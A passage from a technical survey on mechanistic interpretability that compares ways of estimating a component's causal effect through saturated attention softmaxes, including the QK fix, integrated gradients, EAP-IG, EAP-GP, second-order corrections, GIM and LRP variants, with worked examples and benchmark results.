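Kramár and colleagues calculate these compute requirements for four Pythia models and several prompt lengths, and conclude that the best balance between accuracy and compute is not obvious. They do not test the corrected edge estimates against measured edge effects. The method addresses the saturation error at the last connection by construction, but the paper does not show how many important edges it would recover or whether they would justify the extra compute.

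### Explaining the attention pattern separately

Another approach is to explain a head's attention separately, instead of calculating a single score for an early component's effect on the metric. Anthropic's attribution graphs did not include this explanation at first. Their nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that a separate trained network extracts from the model, and their edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. To keep these contributions linear, the graphs freeze the attention weights at their values on the prompt.

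Freezing makes a component's effect through queries and keys exactly zero, whether or not the head is saturated. A feature can still appear in the graph because a head carries it forward through its values, but not because it made the head attend to a certain token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that name.

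Their query-key attributions fill this gap by decomposing the attention logit. The logit is bilinear in the residual stream, meaning that it is linear in the vector at the query's position when the vector at the key's position is fixed, and vice versa. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are those two vectors, each a sum of parts, then, leaving out the scaling factor,

$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{a,b} x_{q,a}^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_{k,b}$$

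The parts are features, a bias, and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each term in the sum comes from one query-side part and one key-side part, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. The calculation uses no gradient through the softmax, so saturation cannot make a term disappear.

Kamath and colleagues checked some of these explanations by changing the features. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, they found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in the input to these heads' queries. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that features can decide an answer through queries. But the researchers chose the feature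 strengths themselves instead of patching in values from another prompt, and they did not test whether AtP would have missed the features.

A large term in a logit can have little effect on attention, because the softmax depends on differences between logits. If a feature adds 5 to the logit of a key that leads its only competitor by 15, removing the feature still leaves that key with almost all the attention. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain this competition. One can also inspect the terms for competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

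A query-key attribution also does not measure an effect on the output. Kamath and colleagues connect the two by using each head's current attention weight to calculate how much the head contributes to an edge between features. This identifies heads whose attention is worth explaining, but it does not predict how the output would change if a query feature moved that attention elsewhere.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains the attention weight itself, using a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream at either token into the token embedding and the outputs of earlier attention heads and MLP layers. It then splits each output further, along directions that the attending head's query and key matrices can read. Each combination of a component and a direction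 is a candidate cause of the attention.

ACC++ scores the candidates by integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path instead of taking one gradient at its end. It attributes the weight after the softmax, so it accounts for competition between positions. It then removes the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. This checks the selected set with the actual softmax, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because the order of removal depends on the estimated scores.

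An earlier version of the method, ACC, used a linear substitute for attention. Franco and colleagues report that, on sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, the average graph shrank from 639 edges with ACC to 154 with ACC++ in GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. They attribute the reduction both to the nonlinear softmax and to the more precise choice of candidates, so the figures do not isolate the benefit of handling the softmax. A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. More direct evidence of accuracy is that removing some of the selected signals from the model often measurably changed its performance.

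ACC++ repeats the procedure for each earlier head it finds, building a graph of what caused each head's attention weights. The graph doesn't explain the information that values carry. The trace stops at MLP layers without explaining why they produced their outputs. ACC++ also treats each MLP layer as one component, so it could identify the layer in the earlier example but not the individual neuron. Another limitation is that Franco and colleagues choose the threshold by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset.

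Query-key attributions and ACC++ both explain attention on one prompt, whereas AtP compares two. In the example, neither method would find the neuron on the clean prompt, because it is inactive there and contributes nothing to the clean logits. On the noise prompt, query-key attributions could show that the neuron's feature favours the second key, and ACC++ could show that removing its layer's signal takes attention away from that key. To learn why a resting head would become active on another prompt, a researcher should therefore apply these methods to the prompt where the head is active.

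### How much of a patch's effect runs through attention weights

How much this missing route matters depends on how often patches act by changing attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by patching the model twice. They let all later computation respond normally in the first run and held every later attention weight at its unpatched value in the second. The difference between the two effects is the part of the patch's effect that comes from changes in later attention weights.

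They did this in six language models with 124 million to one billion parameters, on 78 tasks such as subject-verb agreement, sentiment and factual recall. Each patch replaced the whole residual stream at one token position and layer. Over 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and position, freezing attention kept 90% of the summed effect, so about a tenth of the total in this setting depended on changes in later attention weights.

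Freezing attention removed a larger share of the summed effect, 39%, when they patched only one direction in the residual stream, which they had trained to make the model behave as it does on the other prompt. In one movie review, patching the learned direction at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 0.86 times the effect of replacing the entire prompt, but only 0.09 times when they froze attention. Patching a single direction can therefore act mostly through attention, even when patching the whole state usually does not.

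Neither figure measures how often AtP misses an important neuron or head. The whole residual stream carries many kinds of information, including content that later heads copy through their values, whereas a single neuron might affect only a query. Learned directions are narrower, but training selected them for their effects, so they aren't representative of a model's components either. The effects are also averages over prompt pairs, so opposite changes can cancel. Freezing removes every effect of changed attention weights, not only those that a saturated softmax hides from the gradient, so the 10% is not an estimate of AtP's error from saturation.

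The choice of prompts also matters, because freezing attention removes an effect only if the patch would have changed the attention. If a researcher replaced "Sally" with another aunt's name in both places where it determines the answer, the model would probably attend to the same position in both runs. Freezing attention would then remove almost none of the effect, even though the model has to attend to the name to answer correctly.

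## Other ways to estimate an effect through the softmax

The QK fix calculates the softmax exactly and uses a gradient for everything after it. Other methods change the gradient by averaging it along a path, adding a curvature term, or flattening or skipping the softmax. The earlier two-key head is a simple test for all of them. A patch lowers the logit gap from 6 to −4, which changes the first key's weight by −0.980, but AtP predicts a change of only −0.025.

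### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replace AtP's single gradient with an average. The method takes gradients at several points between a node's clean value $a$ and its noise value $a + \delta$. With $S$ points, each in the middle of one of $S$ equal steps, the estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(n) = \delta^{\top}\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla f\!\left(a + \frac{k - \tfrac12}{S}\,\delta\right)$$

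As $S$ grows, this approaches $f(a+\delta) - f(a)$, the exact effect of the patch. In the two-key head, five steps give these slopes:

| Logit gap | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.045 |

The average slope is 0.098, and multiplying it by −10 gives −0.980. Fewer steps can be much less accurate. One midpoint gives −1.97, two give −0.89 and three give −0.97.

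For the softmax alone, the limit of this average is the difference between the patched and clean attention weights. The QK fix computes that difference with one extra softmax. Integrated gradients can do better than the QK fix only because they also account for nonlinear functions later in the model, such as the neuron in the earlier example that is off on the clean prompt.

Moving only one node at a time along the path takes a lot of compute, because each step needs its own forward and backward pass for that node. Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients this way on attention heads to judge the accuracy of other methods. They estimate that with ten steps, the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Activation patching measures the effects of the same heads exactly with 1,024 forward passes, so this version of integrated gradients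 isn't a useful shortcut.

It was also less accurate in their tests than the theory suggests. For Pythia-410M on sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, the average error on the five most important heads was 17.3% of the range of measured effects when the method used ten steps, and 18.5% when it used 35. Zhang and Wang say this case is difficult because the patches are unusually large, but large patches should matter less as the steps get smaller. Something other than the number of steps probably accounts for much of the error.

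### One path for every node

For circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a model that produces a behaviour, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the first-order estimate to edges. The resulting method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes much less compute, but the paper notes that it fails when the metric's gradient is zero. For example, the KL divergence from the clean output, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, has zero gradient on the clean prompt because it is at its minimum there.

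In 2024, Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It moves all the nodes together from one prompt's values to the other's, so $S$ forward and backward passes are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. Zhang and Wang ran both methods on GPT-2 with 100 examples, and EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds while EAP took 1.6.

Papers describe the path differently. *Beyond Patching* (2026) interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and lets the model compute everything else. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses EAP-IG to decide where to edit a model's knowledge, interpolates the activation on the edge.

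A shared path does not measure the effect of changing one node alone. Suppose two nodes each lower the logit gap by 5. Patching either one alone moves the gap from 6 to 1 and changes the attention weight by −0.27. On the shared path both nodes change together, so the gap falls from 6 to −4 and each node gets half of the total change in weight, or −0.49.

The shared path can also hide a node completely. Suppose a head looks for an aunt's name, and the noise prompt changes that name everywhere. The logit gap is 6 when the query and key come from the same prompt and −4 when they come from different prompts. Patching the query alone therefore changes the weight by −0.980. If the query and key instead move together in straight lines, the gap at a fraction $t$ of the way is

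$$6(1-t)^2 - 8t(1-t) + 6t^2$$

It falls from 6 to 1 at the halfway point, then returns to 6. The moving query weakens the match in the first half and strengthens it by the same amount in the second, so its contributions cancel and its score is exactly zero, even worse than AtP's −0.025. In a real model the cancellation would rarely be exact, since queries and keys needn't move in straight lines when the embeddings do. But prompts that change a name consistently are common, and the shared path is least suited to them.

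EAP-IG nevertheless does well in benchmarks. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which keeps only a model's highest-scoring edges, sets the others to their noise values, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. MIB repeats this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

MIB summarises the resulting curve with two metrics, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the whole model. CMD is the average distance between the circuit's performance and the whole model's, so lower is better. Edin and colleagues object that CMD ranks edges by absolute score, which puts components with negative effects in the circuit and so penalises a method for correctly finding them.

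| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating embeddings | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

These averages cover 11 combinations of model and task, and the embedding version of EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all of them. In 2026, Zhang and Wang ran both methods on six MIB settings and found that EAP-IG had a higher CPR in all six, but a lower CMD in only three. EAP-IG is therefore clearly better than EAP at finding edges that support the right answer, but it is less clear that it reproduces the model's behaviour more closely. Neither test measures the edges that lead into queries and keys separately from other edges, so the improvement could come largely from nonlinear functions outside attention.

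### Paths that avoid flat regions

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a straight path still spends too long in flat regions. For one edge in GPT-2, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. The paper's method starts at the clean activation and uses gradient descent to bring the model's output closer to its output with the noise activation. It rescales every step to a fixed length, so it can leave a region where the gradient is tiny. It then averages the gradients at the points it visits.

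Flat stretches don't bias integrated gradients. If the output hardly changes over part of the path, that part should add almost nothing to the estimate. In the two-key head, the point at a gap of 5 contributes less than 2% of the total, and the five-step estimate is still correct to three decimal places. But a flat stretch uses up steps, which leaves fewer for the steep part.

A path that avoids flat regions can introduce its own error. The total change along a curved path is the sum of each gradient times the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference between the two activations. If every point lay where the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.2, the estimate for the two-key head would be −2 or lower, although the weight can't change by more than 1.

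The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the noise activation. If we treat the logit gap as the activation and start at 6, five steps of length 1 reach only 1 and give an estimate of −0.74, while ten steps reach −4 and give −0.99.

These objections concern the size of an estimated effect, but a method can rank edges well even if it gets the sizes wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on six datasets, using only models from the GPT-2 family. They report that, on the dataset where it did best, its circuits were up to 17.7% more faithful to the full model than circuits of the same size from earlier gradient methods.

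### Adding a curvature term

Another approach keeps the gradient at the clean activation and adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$, which AtP drops. Zhang and Wang calculate this term from a Hessian-vector product (HVP), which is the matrix of second derivatives $H$ multiplied by $\delta$. Differentiating the gradient once more gives the HVP without computing all of $H$. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes, and the backward passes run through the whole network after that activation.

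Adding the second-order term barely helps in the two-key head. The sigmoid's second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which contains the same small factor $p(1-p)$ as its slope. The second-order term is −0.123, so the estimate changes from −0.025 to −0.147, which is still almost seven times too small.

Adding more terms doesn't solve the problem either. The third-order estimate is −0.55, and the fourth-order estimate is −1.54, which is well past the true change. From a starting gap of 6, the series converges only if the gap changes by less than about 6.8, so for a change of 10 the terms eventually grow without limit.

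Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and applies the second-order formula at the start of each. Five steps give −0.999 in the two-key head, an error of 2%. Two steps give −2.16, because the second step starts where the curve is steep and the formula extends the weight's accelerating fall over the rest of the patch.

Their experiments showed a similar pattern. The table gives the same error measure as before, as a percentage. The name task uses sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica.

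| Model and task | AtP | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

Five second-order steps and ten integrated-gradient steps use the same number of backward passes. Across nine combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically tied on seven, and the second-order method was better on two. Both left large errors on factual questions, where the second-order method's error after five steps ranged from 32% to 64% across five models.

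Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, not queries or keys, so these results don't isolate attention. Their second derivatives include the softmaxes of later heads along with every other nonlinear function in those layers. AtP ranks GPT-2's head 11 in layer 4, a duplicate-token head, 27th. One second-order step raised its estimated effect from 0.17 to 0.40, against a measured effect of 0.77, and moved it up to 12th.

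The same calculation provides a warning sign. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the AtP estimate. With two keys, or one patched key, it simplifies to

$$\tilde R = \tfrac12\,|\delta|\,|1 - 2p|$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the logit gap and $p$ is the clean weight. The small factor $p(1-p)$ cancels, so saturation doesn't hide the problem. The example scores 5.0, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3.

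But the score doesn't show whether the patch raises or lowers the logit gap. If the gap rises from 6 to 16, the score is also 5.0, although the attention weight changes by only 0.002. A saturated head's score exceeds the threshold whenever the gap changes by more than about 0.6. If attention starts evenly split, the score is zero for a patch of any size, even when the AtP estimate is five times too large.

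A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the components that the score flags. With a single step, this can't save much compute, because the score already includes the correction. It could save compute with the multi-step version, but activation patching gives a flagged head's exact effect in only one forward pass. So the score may be more useful for choosing which components to verify than which to correct.

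Calculating second-order terms for many heads at once raises another problem. To keep the cost down, Zhang and Wang describe taking every head's correction from one product that covers all the heads. The part of that product belonging to head $i$ is

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term concerns patching head $i$ alone. The other terms describe how changes to the remaining heads would alter head $i$'s gradient, so this shortcut mixes in interactions between heads, much as EAP-IG's shared path does. Computing a separate product for each head avoids this, but takes more compute than activation patching.

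### Flattening the softmax in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues designed their softmax correction to address self-repair, but it also raises gradients in saturated heads. They leave the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, they divide the logits by a temperature $T = 2$, recompute the softmax, and use the flatter weights to calculate gradients.

In the two-key head, dividing the logits by $T = 2$ halves the gap from 6 to 3, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.045 instead of 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by −10 gives an estimate of −0.45. The exact derivative of a softmax with divided logits includes another factor of $1/T$, which would make the estimate −0.23. The published algorithm computes gradients from the flatter weights, a description compatible with either result. The extra factor wouldn't change how queries and keys in one head rank against each other, but it would halve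 their scores relative to those of values.

Both estimates are much closer to the true change of −0.980 than AtP's −0.025, but the method doesn't use the head's attention after the patch. If the gap rises from 6 to 16, the estimate without the extra factor is +0.45, although the true change is 0.002. The QK fix gives the correct change in both cases.

Raising the temperature also gives credit to redundant tokens, as Edin and colleagues intended. In the earlier three-position head with logits of 0, 0 and −10, it changes the estimate for the redundant first key from −0.0002 to −0.025. The estimate for the third key, whose true effect is −0.987, changes from −0.0003 to −0.050. Patching the first key alone has almost no effect, so its larger estimate is a new false positive in a search for single-node effects.

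The full method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), also changes the backward pass by treating the scale factor in layer normalization as fixed and halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. A query's gradient passes through two such products, so GIM's estimate for the two-key head is only −0.11, or −0.06 with the factor of $1/T$. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one side of a product more than the other.

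To see what each change contributes, they removed the changes one at a time and measured how well the method identified important input tokens. They used this task because it takes less compute than finding circuits. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the change after removing the lowest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. Six datasets and two measures give 12 comparisons per model.

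- In Llama-3.2 1B, all 12 results were better with the temperature change than without it.
- In Qwen-2.5 3B, 11 of the 12 were better with it.
- In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 10 of the 12 were better without it. On a fact-checking dataset, for example, comprehensiveness rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when they removed it.

For Llama-3.2 3B, the temperature change made little difference in most comparisons. The other two parts of GIM usually mattered more. In Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, removing the layer normalization change lowered comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36, while removing the temperature change lowered it only to 0.68.

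Edin and colleagues also added the temperature change to ordinary EAP without their other two changes. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, comprehensiveness rose in 11, fell in 15 and stayed the same in four. They conclude that the three changes work best together. But token scores combine every route through the model, so these results don't show whether the temperature change finds the right queries and keys. The best temperature varied between models and datasets, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

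How well GIM as a whole performs depends on the metric. In MIB, it had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in all 11 combinations, and the two tied on average CMD. Zhang and Wang didn't include GIM in their MIB tests, but their scores for EAP and EAP-IG are close to Edin and colleagues' in most of the six settings they share, so a rough comparison is possible. In that comparison, GIM's CPR matches or exceeds that of the five-step second-order method in all six settings, while the CMD results are mixed.

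Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the measured effects of single heads and found significantly larger errors than plain AtP's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the name task, GIM's error was 55%, compared with 18% for AtP. GIM's reduced gradients could account for some of the difference, but its rankings were also worse. On average, its top five heads overlapped with the true top five by 75%, compared with 88% for AtP. These results aren't surprising, because GIM is meant to estimate joint effects.

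In a smaller experiment by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM instead reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The two experiments use different summaries of the error, and Zhang and Wang don't reconcile the results. The smaller one also includes a reimplementation of AtP\*, but by their description this version linearises the softmax, whereas the QK fix recomputes it, so its results are weak evidence about the QK fix.

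### Holding attention constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs to each operation, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. The CP-LRP variant treats attention weights as constants and sends the whole score through the values, so queries and keys get no credit, as in Anthropic's original attribution graphs. The AttnLRP variant sends half of the score through the attention weights, then uses a first-order approximation to pass that half through the softmax.

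AttnLRP's softmax rule effectively multiplies each logit by its ordinary gradient, so it has the same weakness as AtP. If the two-key head's logits are 6 and 0 and the output is the first key's weight, the first logit gets a score of 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015, which AttnLRP's rule for products then halves.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) compared both variants with leave-one-out effects, the change in output from removing a single input feature. On two sentiment datasets with Google's BERT model, CP-LRP's scores correlated better with these effects, although one would expect AttnLRP to be more accurate because it includes attention. AttnLRP did better on a different test, which removes many features in order of their scores.

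A bad estimate of the effect through attention can be worse than no estimate. If the true effect through this route is $r$ and the estimate is $\hat r$, leaving the route out causes an error of $|r|$, and including it causes an error of $|\hat r - r|$. Leaving it out is therefore better whenever the estimate has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as the true effect.

| Logit gap, before → after | True change in weight | First-order estimate | Error with the estimate | Error with attention held constant |
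|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → −10 | −0.500 | −2.500 | 2.000 | 0.500 |
| 6 → −4 | −0.980 | −0.025 | 0.955 | 0.980 |

Omission helps a great deal when attention starts evenly split. In a saturated head it hardly matters, because the first-order estimate is already close to zero. This fits what You and colleagues found when they changed one layer at a time. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and late layers, several of which had flatter attention, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in early layers. (Their main measure was correlation, so the comparison of errors explains the result only approximately.)

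You et al. suggest two ways the softmax rule could go wrong, neither of which involves saturation. When all the logits are equal, the head still produces nonzero weights, and LRP attributes this default behaviour to the inputs. When the logits are large but similar, attention looks flat, but removing one input could change it substantially, which a first-order approximation misses.

They also found a problem in how AttnLRP handles products. It splits the score equally between two factors at a time, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives them scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero would change the output by 24. GIM takes its halving rule from AttnLRP, so it seems to have the same problem.

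### Comparing the methods

The estimates below are for the two-key head, where the true change is −0.980. No experiment on these alternatives measures how well they recover saturated queries and keys specifically.

| Method | Estimate | Compute | Treatment of saturation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | −0.025 | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes | Uses the flat clean gradient | Misses queries and keys with large effects in Pythia-12B |
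| QK fix | −0.980 | Less than two further forward passes for all queries and keys | Recomputes the softmax exactly | Correct for the softmax by construction, but no evidence on how closely AtP\* matches measured effect sizes (Kramár and colleagues) |
| Integrated gradients, one node at a time | −0.980 (five steps) | One forward and one backward pass per step and node | Averages over flat and steep regions | Lower error than AtP on heads, but up to 64% on factual questions (Zhang and Wang) |
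| EAP-IG | −0.980 if no other node moves; can be 0 | One forward and one backward pass per step for all edges | Averages, but mixes in other nodes' changes | Higher CPR than EAP in all 11 MIB combinations (Edin and colleagues) |
| EAP-GP | −0.74 (five steps of length 1) | Extra gradients to choose the path | Moves away from flat regions | Up to 17.7% more faithful circuits, GPT-2 family only (Zhang and colleagues) |
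| Second-order, one step | −0.147 | One forward and two backward passes | Adds curvature, which is also small | Usually lowers error on heads, but doubled it in one case (Zhang and Wang) |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.999 | Five times as much as one step | Recalculates slope and curvature along the path | About as accurate as integrated gradients on heads (Zhang and Wang) |
| Temperature of 2 | −0.23 or −0.45 | About the same as AtP | Takes the gradient from a flatter softmax | Helps in some models, but mostly hurts in Qwen-2.5 1.5B (Edin and colleagues) |
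| Attention held constant | 0 | No more than AtP | Removes the query-key route | Closer to leave-one-out effects than AttnLRP in BERT (You and colleagues) |
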